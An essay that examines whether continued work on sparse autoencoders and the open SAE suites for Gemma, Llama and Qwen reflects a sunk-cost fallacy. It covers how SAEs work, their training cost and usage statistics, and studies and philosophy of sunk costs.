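# Sunk investment in shared interpretability tools and the search for new uses

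## Sparse autoencoders and the claim about sunk investment

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, took up the method in 2023 and spent much of 2024 improving it. Some groups trained many SAEs on openly available models and released them freely. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is the best-known of these collections, and anyone can browse its contents on the website Neuronpedia.

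In 2025 SAEs did worse than simpler techniques on several practical tasks, and their supporters began to emphasize another use, finding concepts inside a model that nobody had specified beforehand. The evidence may have justified this shift. A less flattering explanation is sunk cost, meaning an investment that no later decision can recover. On this account, people had put so much money, computing and reputation into the tools that they went looking for a use for them. Judging between the two explanations requires some knowledge of what an SAE does and what people originally wanted from it.

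### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Everything the model computes about the text to reach its answer has to pass through these lists. The obvious way to read a list is one neuron (one position in the list) at a time.

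Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. This works because few concepts are relevant at a time. Google DeepMind's post launching *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example that a model will use the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs when writing about omelettes, but probably won't use relativity when writing about omelettes.

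Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model whose neurons are readable from the start, but gave up. Part of their reasoning can be shown with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the neuron with the mixed meaning because its loss is lower, so they turned to a separate tool that sorts out the mixture after training.

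### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper behind the suite, write them as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The encoder (top line) multiplies it by a table of learned weights and adds some constants to give every dictionary entry a score. The function σ sets most of these scores to zero. In Gemma Scope, each entry has its own learned threshold, and any score below it becomes zero; some other designs keep only the K highest scores. The decoder (bottom line) adds up the dictionary directions of the entries with nonzero scores, each scaled by its score, to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Lieberum and colleagues call a dictionary entry a latent, to distinguish it from any concepts the model itself may contain.

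Training adjusts the weights, over billions of activations, to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right-hand term is λ times the number of active latents. Raising λ makes the descriptions shorter but the copies less accurate.

As a toy example, suppose a model reads "the City of Light" and one layer's activation is x = (2.1, 1.0, 3.0, 0.2). The SAE has three latents, each with a threshold of 0.5, and no added constants.

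| Latent | Encoder weights | Score | After threshold | Dictionary direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | (1, 0, 0, −0.5) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| "city" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| "cooking" | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 3, 0). The copy is off by 0.1 in the first place and 0.2 in the last, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With λ at 0.1 and two latents active, the loss is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. "Cooking" stays off because switching it on at a strength of 0.1 would cut the error to 0.03 but add 0.1 to the penalty, raising the loss to 0.33. In the third neuron, "France" supplies 2 of the 3 units and "city" supplies 1, but someone looking at that neuron alone could not tell the two contributions apart.

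In practice, SAE dictionaries have far more latents than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Training uses no concept labels, and the loss doesn't measure whether a latent matches a concept. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory, so they relied partly on inspecting latents by hand.

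One impressive result was a latent that responds to Arabic script. The script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this latent because it was easy to check.

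### Labels, transcoders, probes and steering vectors

A latent starts out as an unnamed number in a list. To label it, researchers usually show another language model some passages on which the latent is active and some on which it is inactive, and ask what the active ones have in common. DeepMind's launch post shows a latent that activates on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and on similar phrases, and so appears to concern idioms. Researchers can then score the label by how accurately a model uses it to predict the latent's activity on new text. The labels are still guesses, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of DeepMind's interpretability team, remark that the latents activated by an arbitrary sentence typed into Neuronpedia do not perfectly fit a crisp explanation.

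A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input rather than reconstructing an activation. It also does this through a few active latents, which helps researchers trace how one latent affects another later in the model.

Linear probes and steering vectors are simpler alternatives to SAEs that need no dictionary. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to read one chosen property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour, and a single pair of contrasting prompts can be enough to compute one. An SAE can be used in place of either, since a latent's activity can serve as a detector and turning the latent up or down steers the model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows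 yet.

SAEs differ from probes mainly in when researchers make the investment. Lieberum and colleagues point out that SAEs, unlike probes and steering vectors, can be very expensive and difficult to train. A researcher who trains a probe already has a question and loses little if the answer disappoints. A researcher who trains a suite of SAEs makes most of the investment before anyone has a question, and then needs to find questions the SAEs could help answer. That is probably why people raise sunk cost about SAEs and not about probes.

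### Three hopes

In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' post, a member of the team recalled the original goals for SAEs: ideally a complete decomposition, a crisp representation of concepts, and the discovery of "unknown unknowns". Each goal requires something quite different from the method.

A complete decomposition would list everything a model represents. An auditor could then, in principle, check the list and establish that it contains nothing like deliberate deception. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who took part in the same discussion, calls this plan "enumerative safety". The early papers gave some grounds for this hope. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models without human labels. This hope has fared worst. Google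 DeepMind's team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the approximation error of SAE dictionaries shows no sign of going away. Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations.

Crisp detection and control is a more modest goal. The user already has a concept in mind and wants a latent that tracks it cleanly, either to monitor the model for that concept or to change the model's behaviour by adjusting the latent. Bricken and colleagues listed both uses among the things a good decomposition would allow. Anthropic made the idea famous in 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude", a chatbot that brought the bridge into every conversation after researchers amplified one latent. Simple methods compete most directly with SAEs on these tasks, because a person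 who can name a concept can usually collect examples for a probe or just write a prompt. Most of SAEs' losses in 2025 were on these tasks.

Discovery requires less: some of the latents must be meaningful, and a person must notice one and then check it by other means. Researchers hoped to make such discoveries before SAEs were applied to language models. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah asked for methods able to find "unknown and unanticipated algorithms" so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had thought to test for. DeepMind made a similar point in its July 2024 launch post, explaining that researchers can find structure they did not predict because they never tell the SAE what to look for.

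Some proposed uses fit none of these categories. Marks estimates that discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that most of the rest lies in overseeing a model's reasoning where no data exist to isolate the part one is worried about. His example is a classifier that relies on gender when it should not. Gender is a well-known concept, but without labelled examples that separate it from the legitimate cues, an ordinary probe has no data from which to learn it. A person can still read the latents' labels and switch off the ones about gender. Marks concedes that simply deleting gendered words was later found to work well on the same task, which weakens the demonstration, but he thinks the argument still holds.

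All this complicates the charge of repurposing, which means presenting a method as a tool for a new task after it did poorly at an earlier one. Discovery was already one of the hopes for SAEs before 2025. The people who now recommend SAEs for discovery kept the least demanding of those hopes and dropped or played down the others. They might have done this to protect an investment, or because they were responding to the results.

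### The claim, step by step

The sunk-investment explanation makes four assertions, each leaning on the one before:

1. Research groups built large public tools around SAEs.
2. SAEs then suffered setbacks on practical tasks.
3. The existence of the tools created pressure to find new uses for them.
4. That pressure, more than evidence that SAEs work, kept the method in use.

DeepMind put more than 400 SAEs into Gemma Scope's main release alone. SAEs have also had setbacks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary probing methods brought no consistent gain, and Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team would put less work into SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for one common design, random baselines remain competitive with fully trained SAEs on four key measures.

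Researchers disagree about what the setbacks mean. Marks argues that when a method from outside interpretability beats SAEs at some task, this usually shows that the task did not need interpretability, which counts against the whole field and not against SAEs in particular. He counts ordinary linear probes as outside methods when they are used only as classifiers. Smith and colleagues reply that if SAEs are to be justified by their practical usefulness, losing to a probe on a task people care about still counts against them.

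The shift of emphasis is also easy to document. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs suit the discovery of unknown concepts even if other tools are better for acting on known ones. DeepMind's December 2025 essay likewise calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but says they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

The claim that the tools created pressure is about motives and incentives, and it needs testing. Two remarks by Smith and colleagues are suggestive. They write that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail", and they speculate that the interpretability community has somewhat over-invested in SAEs. But the hammer remark comes in a passage about how hard it is to learn anything general from one success or failure, and they made it while cutting back their own SAE work, which is roughly the opposite of what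 people trapped by past spending do. The order of events doesn't settle much either, because people would use the tools for being free even if they never thought about what the tools had cost. DeepMind's essay says that interpretability researchers, including its own team, have a strong bias toward "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. That bias is another possible explanation, since it could keep SAEs popular even if nobody had spent much on them.

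The last assertion is the hardest to establish because it is a comparison. It requires an estimate of how good the evidence for SAEs is, and that evidence has changed. Jørgensen and Hansen retested SAEs on a steering benchmark where they had done badly, choosing latents using labelled Stack Exchange posts instead of relying on Neuronpedia's automatic labels. They also tuned each latent's steering strength separately. SAE steering then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than plain prompting. Some of the earlier failure therefore probably came from the labels and settings rather than the dictionary, although needing labelled data removes part of what made SAEs attractive.

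Some people with little invested in SAEs also support them. Garriga-Alonso writes that SAEs did not help at all in his own interpretability research on small recurrent networks, and that he did not share in the excitement of 2024. He still wants the work to continue because he thinks finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to fully understand how it thinks. That argument is open to doubt, but it does not depend on Gemma Scope having been built.

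## What the open suites contain, what they cost and who uses them

Four large open suites of SAEs came out between mid-2024 and spring 2026, and the sunk-cost explanation is mainly about the resources that went into them. How strong that explanation is depends on what the suites cost and how much of that spending would be lost if researchers gave up on SAEs.

### Four suites

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model: the attention output, which carries information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. They also covered three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model. The release contains over 2,000 SAEs. The usual figure of 400 doesn't count the several versions of each, which have different numbers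 of active latents.

Llama Scope, by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, is the only one of the four suites from a university. It has 256 SAEs, all for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of dictionary in two widths for each of the model's 32 layers. According to the comparison of open suites in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it covers the same three sites as Gemma Scope and adds transcoders.

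Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both the base version, which continues a text, and the version tuned for chat. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists four SAEs for each site in each layer, one for each combination of two widths and two levels of sparsity. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, which brings the count to about 4,500 SAEs. The suite also includes transcoders for every layer and some dictionaries that span several layers.

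Alibaba's suite, which the Qwen Team describes in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers only the residual stream, at every layer of seven models. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token.

| Suite | Models covered | Number of SAEs | Latents per SAE | Data stored | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | over 400, or over 2,000 with all sparsity levels | 16,000 to 1 million | about 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) | over 20% of GPT-3's |
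| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 32,000 or 128,000 | – | – |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | about 4,500 | 16,000 to 1 million | about 110 petabytes | – |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 | 32,000 to 128,000 | – | – |

The 110-petabyte figure comes from Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which also reports over 1 trillion trained parameters. At four bytes each, a trillion parameters take up about 4 terabytes, less than a twenty-thousandth of the total. Nearly all the rest must be working material, chiefly activations that the team saved to train the SAEs on. Lieberum and colleagues also saved activations for the first suite, because keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again to regenerate them. The storage figure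 is a poor measure of sunk cost because the owner can wipe the disks and reuse them once training ends.

Computing is a better measure, because nobody can get it back. The first Gemma Scope used over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. In their launch post, Lieberum and colleagues also put it at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the computing for the larger model that helped to teach it.

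### What one project saves

Suppose a university group wants to study a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and needs an SAE like the ones in Gemma Scope. A rough estimate of what it would cost to train one rests on these assumptions:

- The SAE has 131,072 latents and trains on 8 billion tokens, as in Gemma Scope.
- The group has eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google processor for AI work, and matches the speed that Lieberum and colleagues report for them: 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations.
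- Running the language model as far as its middle layer takes about 9 billion operations per token, training the SAE takes about 5.6 billion, and the chips are equally efficient at both.
- All three sites cost the same.
- A chip-hour costs $2, and the estimate leaves out disk space, salaries and failed runs.

Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches. At 45 milliseconds each, they take 24 hours on eight chips, or 195 chip-hours. Producing the activations takes about 310 chip-hours, 1.6 times as many. The table extends this calculation to larger projects. A project that covers the whole model has to run all of the model's layers, but only once if it saves the activations.

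| What the group trains | SAE training (chip-hours) | Producing activations (chip-hours) | Computing cost | Disk space to save activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 195 | 310 | $1,000 | 100 TiB |
| Five SAEs for one layer, with different sparsity | 975 | 310 | $2,600 | 100 TiB |
| One SAE for each site in all 42 layers | 24,600 | 620 | $50,000 | 12,600 TiB |

A group that downloads the SAEs needs a file of about 3.8 gigabytes in place of what the top row lists. The saving is modest for one layer but very large for the whole model, where disk space may be a bigger obstacle than computing. A group training only a few SAEs could avoid storing activations by feeding them straight into training, but it would have to rerun the model for every new attempt.

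Most projects belong near the top of the table. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the SAEs for just four layers of each model to people looking for latents connected with some behaviour, and the sets covering every layer for circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. A suite is so expensive because it covers every layer, and many users don't need full coverage. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for a single layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

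The estimate also assumes that the group would train to Google's standard. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours to train on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, including the time spent collecting activations. For the much smaller GPT-2 Small, an early release, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, reports that training times fell from 20 hours to 3 within about a week. A group content with a rougher SAE saves an afternoon or two by downloading one, plus the trouble of learning to train it. A group that only needs a probe saves nothing, since it had no reason to train an SAE.

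The same assumptions give a rough price for the whole of Gemma Scope. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, and Gemma Scope took about a fifth of that. At the speed above, this is about 270,000 chip-hours, or a little over half a million dollars. Few university groups could spend that much on one tool, but it is a small sum for Google. If past investment does influence DeepMind's choices, staff time and reputation are more likely to be the main reasons than the computing bill.

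### Why the weights lose value

An SAE works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. In the earlier toy example, "France" was a pattern over the first and third neurons. Another model will usually store the same concept in a different pattern, and its activations may also differ in length. They have 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. There is no simple way to convert a dictionary trained on one model for use on the other.

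Models are replaced quickly. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, less than eight months after Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after Gemma 3, and Gemma 4 was out by June 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, shows over 14 million downloads for the most popular version. The same page lists Google's collections, including both Gemma Scope suites but no such suite for Gemma 4.

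The same has happened with Qwen. An outside user has already trained a new set, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, for a model newer than any in Alibaba's suite. The new model has 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers, as does Qwen3.5-27B, which Alibaba had covered, so the old SAEs would at least have run on it. The user still trained a new SAE for each layer, using about 110 million tokens of code per SAE, a small fraction of what Gemma Scope used.

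A suite can fail to meet its users' needs even when its models are current. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduces another suite for Qwen3, a month after the Qwen-Scope paper. The new suite was meant to provide SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions that people deploy, whereas Alibaba had mostly used base models. It was also meant to use public training data and cover the attention and MLP outputs.

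Anyone who wants to audit the newest models needs new SAE weights, but the older suites keep some of their value. Someone who wants to know how language models work in general can still study Gemma 2, and may prefer it because others have already published on the same latents. Decode Research's *SAELens*, the most visible software library for loading and training SAEs, still uses a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B as the first example in its documentation. Researchers can also use a model's dictionary to study its close relatives. OX-PIXL's *MMDiff* trains SAEs on a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to handle images and compares them with Llama Scope's to see what the adaptation changed.

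This weakens one version of the sunk-cost explanation, in which researchers keep using SAEs because the tools already exist and cost nothing more. That version fits a student working on Gemma 2 today, but not the organisation that builds the suites, which has to pay again for each generation of models.

### Building later tools from earlier ones

A builder can reuse SAE training within one generation of models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the SAEs for chat models by taking the finished SAEs for the base models and continuing to train them on conversations. The prompts came from public collections, and Gemma wrote the replies. Earlier DeepMind work had found that most latents carry over from a base model to its chat version. Starting from the base SAEs sped up training and made the two versions directly comparable.

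They used a similar shortcut for the multi-layer dictionaries. A concept may be spread over several layers, so that separate SAEs each capture only part of it. Crosscoders address this by reconstructing several layers from one shared set of latents, and cross-layer transcoders do the same for the computations of many MLPs. Both take a lot of compute, which in a simple implementation grows with the square of the number of layers, because a latent in one layer can contribute to every later one.

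McDougall and colleagues first tried joining the single-layer dictionaries end to end, but this produced many latents in different layers for roughly the same concept. They then went through the layers in order and chose latents from the beginning of each dictionary, which their training method, Matryoshka, makes usable on its own. After choosing each latent, they ruled out the most similar one in each later layer. They started training the combined dictionary with many active latents and gradually reduced the number over 50,000 steps. In the crosscoder they examined, the directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened when the single-layer SAEs were trained.

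Once a team has trained single-layer SAEs on a model, more elaborate dictionaries for that model cost less to train. This saving is an ordinary economic reason to continue, though from the outside it looks much like attachment to past spending. The saving doesn't extend to the next generation. The second Gemma Scope was trained without the weights of the first, but it reused the training recipe, with the same three sites, batch size and learning rate, and largely the same way of dividing the work among chips.

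### What would be left without SAEs

If researchers stopped using SAEs, the weights would be the largest loss. A few individual directions might still serve as steering vectors, but the dictionaries as a whole would have no purpose. The labels would also become useless, because a label such as "idioms" describes one latent in one dictionary. The software that writes and scores labels would keep some value, since the same procedure works on ordinary neurons.

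The Gemma Scope 2 team adapted the training code that Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma had designed for the original suite, and used much of it for transcoders and crosscoders as well as SAEs. Most of the code would remain useful if researchers abandoned only SAEs, but little of it would if they gave up on learned dictionaries altogether.

Pipelines for collecting activations are useful beyond SAEs, since probes and steering vectors need activations too. Along with Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues released Mishax, a software tool for reading and altering a model's internal computations, which had supported much of their work on the suite. But some of the infrastructure is far larger than other methods require, such as a probe trained on a few thousand labelled examples. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without delays means reading over a gibibyte of data per second, so Lieberum and colleagues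 built servers that fed the same activations to many training jobs at once.

Staff skill probably keeps its value best outside SAE work, though nobody can put a figure on it. An engineer who has learned to split huge dictionaries across many chips can apply that to other large training jobs. Knowing how to stop a sparsity penalty from ruining a training run is much less useful elsewhere. The computing and the weights it produced have the clearest price, but they are more specific to SAEs than the staff skills and software are.

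### Measured use

Few direct figures show how much the suites are used. Hugging Face does not track downloads for the landing page of Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, which holds no weights anyway. The page by Qwen (2026) for one of Alibaba's 14 groups of SAEs showed 168 downloads in a month. Likes, which registered users can give to a page, are a weaker sign of interest. The landing page of Lieberum and colleagues had 162 likes in spring 2025, Google's *gemma-scope-2* had 70 about two months after its release, and OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope* had 26 in mid-2026.

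SAELens can load weights from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, so its downloads are a rough guide to interest in all three. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, recorded 2,577 downloads a month on its *sae-lens* page in mid-2024, before Gemma Scope came out, and 16,800 a month by spring 2025. A year later, depscope's *sae-lens* page listed 18,241 a week, or nearly 80,000 a month. The last figure comes from a different service, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but interest does not seem to have collapsed after the disappointing results of early 2025.

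These numbers count installations, not people. A researcher who works in online notebooks may reinstall SAELens every session, and automated tests and mirror sites download it too. The number of published versions rose from 132 to 239 between the last two counts, which gave mirrors many more files to fetch. Some users install the library to train their own SAEs and never use an open suite.

Counts of dependent software, by contrast, understate use. Ecosyste.ms listed only two packages that depended on SAELens in spring 2025, the same number as the year before, but it covers only packages in the public registry, and most research code is never published there. The code page of Decode Research shows about 1,000 stars, which are bookmarks, and 196 forks, which are copies made by others. Neither figure distinguishes use in a working project from passing curiosity.

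Citations have a similar problem. *Qwen-Scope* cites the papers on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to support a general remark that SAEs have become a foundational tool, although Alibaba trained its own weights. A paper that used Gemma Scope to show that SAEs fail at some task would also add to the citation count.

Comparing SAEs with other methods is even harder. A linear probe needs only a few lines of code and a general statistics library, so almost none of its users appear in these statistics. SAEs could look more popular simply because they need special software and large files.

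## When past spending should affect the next decision

Download counts can't show why people keep using SAEs. Their reasons could be sensible or mistaken, depending on how past spending affects the decision.

### The fallacy and a test for it

The sunk cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it. In standard economics, only future costs and benefits should count, since no choice made now can change past ones. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe two friends with tickets to a football game on the day of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a radio contest and decides to stay at home. The other paid $12 for his and wants to go, although the $12 is gone either way and the storm and the game are the same for both.

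The philosopher Ryan Doody (2020) gives a more careful definition in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. A person honours sunk costs if they choose one option but would have chosen another had they spent nothing, with everything else held fixed. Suppose someone has a $100 opera ticket and still looks forward to the evening, but would never have paid $1,000 at the door. Going to the opera doesn't honour a sunk cost, because holding everything else fixed means they still have the ticket, and they would also go if they had got it for free.

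By this test, a student who uses Gemma Scope but would never have trained her own SAEs does not commit the sunk cost fallacy, because she spent nothing on them, like someone who found a ticket. The case of Google DeepMind is harder to judge because it paid for the training. The answer depends on whether its researchers would use the same SAEs if another company had trained them and given them away.

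### What the experiments found

Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk-cost effect on real theatregoers. They charged the first 60 people to ask for a 1982–83 season ticket at Ohio University's theatre the normal $15, $2 less or $7 less, chosen at random. They left out six people who were buying as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

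The evidence for this famous result is fairly weak. The early differences pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. People who saved $7 also went about as often as people who saved $2, although they had paid $5 less. Perhaps a discount of any size makes a ticket seem less worth using.

Another of their studies is closer to the situation of an SAE team. Students imagined running an airline that was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. A separate group of 60 considered spending $1 million to start developing such a plane against the same competitor, and only 10 said they would. Arkes and Blumer worried that this group might expect a $1 million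 plane to be shoddy, so they raised the price to $10 million for another 60 students, and again only 10 said yes.

The control doesn't fully isolate the effect of past spending. Students in the original group could get a $10 million plane for one more million, and nobody in the comparison groups had that offer. Some of them may have ignored the past spending and chosen to finish because it was cheap. The same ambiguity arises with SAEs, where an outside observer can't tell whether work continues because of past investment or because it takes little further effort.

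Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups of students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those who had already invested gave it 41 on average, and those who hadn't gave it 34. If past spending caused that gap, a team can invest more while sincerely believing that the evidence supports doing so, and its confidence is a less reliable guide to the project's prospects than it seems.

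Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 study, participants played a financial executive who gives $10 million in development money to one of a company's two product lines, learns how it did over the next five years, and then divides another $20 million between the two. Some participants made the first choice themselves, and others read that somebody else had made it. People put far more money into a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

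Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the study in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had, and did not reproduce his result. Participants gave more money to the line that was doing well, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference. The replication omitted Staw's request that people who made the initial choice briefly justify it in writing, which Białek and colleagues thought made the result harder to interpret. That step may matter here, though, because researchers who release a tool usually publish a long justification of it.

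Other results are mixed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks replications of Staw's study, also lists a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt with a mixed outcome. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) found a sunk cost effect across experiments with 1,592 people, who were more willing to go through with a futile and immoral action after someone had invested in it. But Białek and colleagues cite a study whose participants showed the effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse in a behavioural task. Much of what researchers put into SAEs is mental work, and Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an apparent sunk cost effect for mental effort.

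The sunk cost effect probably exists in some settings, but it isn't reliable enough to assume that it influences the people who built SAE suites. Showing that it does would take evidence about what they did.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Doody describes experiments by Chip Heath in which people abandoned a project once its total cost exceeded its value, even when finishing would have lost them less. In Doody's example, someone buys an old house to renovate and resell, but the market falls so far that they can't recover the total expense, so they resell the house as it is. If the house had been a gift, they would have renovated it first. Someone would be making this mistake if they stopped using free SAE weights that suited their task because they thought the field had over-invested in SAEs.

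### Reasons for attending to past costs

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is rational in a broad range of situations to let sunk costs influence behaviour. They point to the information past spending carries, reputation, and limits on money and time.

An organisation that spends heavily on a tool presumably has its reasons, so an outsider who doesn't know them can treat the spending as weak evidence that the tool is worthwhile. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, apply a similar idea to investors with limited memory, who can use past spending as a record of what they once believed. In 2024, the size of Gemma Scope gave newcomers some reason to take SAEs seriously. By 2026, they could read the results of direct tests, which are far better evidence than past spending.

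Reputation matters to anyone who releases tools for others to build on. If a lab dropped every tool within a year, few outsiders would bother to learn the next one. That would justify keeping Gemma Scope online, fixing its bugs and answering questions about it, but not overstating how well it works, which would damage the lab's reputation more in the end.

Limits on money and time affect small groups most. A doctoral student who has spent two years learning to train SAEs and has one year left may be right to finish an SAE thesis even if another method is better, because she no longer has enough time to switch. Her past spending matters because it used up time she could have spent on something else. This reason hardly applies to a company with Google's resources.

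Bad news about a project can be a reason to continue it for a while. In *Rational Escalation*, Dmitriy Chulkov treats a struggling project as an option to receive more information, which is valuable when the outcome is uncertain. In his simulations, projects were more likely to continue when the signals were of higher quality, because each additional signal was then worth more. This reasoning would justify a limited experiment that could settle whether SAEs find concepts that other methods miss. It gives much less support to open-ended work whose only test is inspecting latents by hand, since another year of that might not reduce the uncertainty.

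The philosopher Thomas Kelly makes a bolder defence of honouring sunk costs. As Brian Weatherson summarises it in *Sunk Costs* (2004), Kelly argues that a later choice can redeem an earlier effort, because part of an action's value depends on what comes of it. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of Kelly's examples, a person who would prefer that other people's sacrifices for a valuable goal not be in vain. A researcher might feel that way about the engineers who spent months on Gemma Scope.

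Weatherson mainly objects that Kelly needs a fuller account of which past actions deserve redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox baseball team, which kept fielding Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary. A team has no obligation to keep playing a bad signing. The computing used to build an SAE suite seems more like Clark's salary than like a sacrifice, though the engineers' time may be different.

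Even if their work deserves redeeming, it doesn't follow that anyone has to keep using SAEs. In a passage that Doody quotes, Kelly describes a desire for past sacrifices to help achieve the goal they were originally made for. SAE research aimed to understand AI models well enough to make them safer, and an unrelated use for the weights would not serve that goal. Ying Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, makes a related point with an invented songwriter who gives up a great deal for music, fails, and meets a good partner through her job in a coffee shop. The sacrifice led to the relationship, but most people wouldn't say that the relationship redeemed it. Liu thinks people usually redeem a failure by learning a lesson from it and putting that lesson to good use. Building a better method from what researchers learned from the failures of SAEs would redeem the investment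 at least as well as running SAEs for another year.

Doody's own defence of honouring sunk costs is that people do it when it lets them hide a lost bet or a change of heart. He compares the opera ticket with a raincoat rented for a camping trip on which it never rains. The money is wasted in both cases, but people feel drawn to use the ticket and not the raincoat. Someone who goes to the opera can appear to have wanted to go all along, whereas wearing a raincoat in the sun can't hide that the rental was wasted. Doody thinks it is reasonable to want to hide such things, since people prefer to work with those who look reliable and successful.

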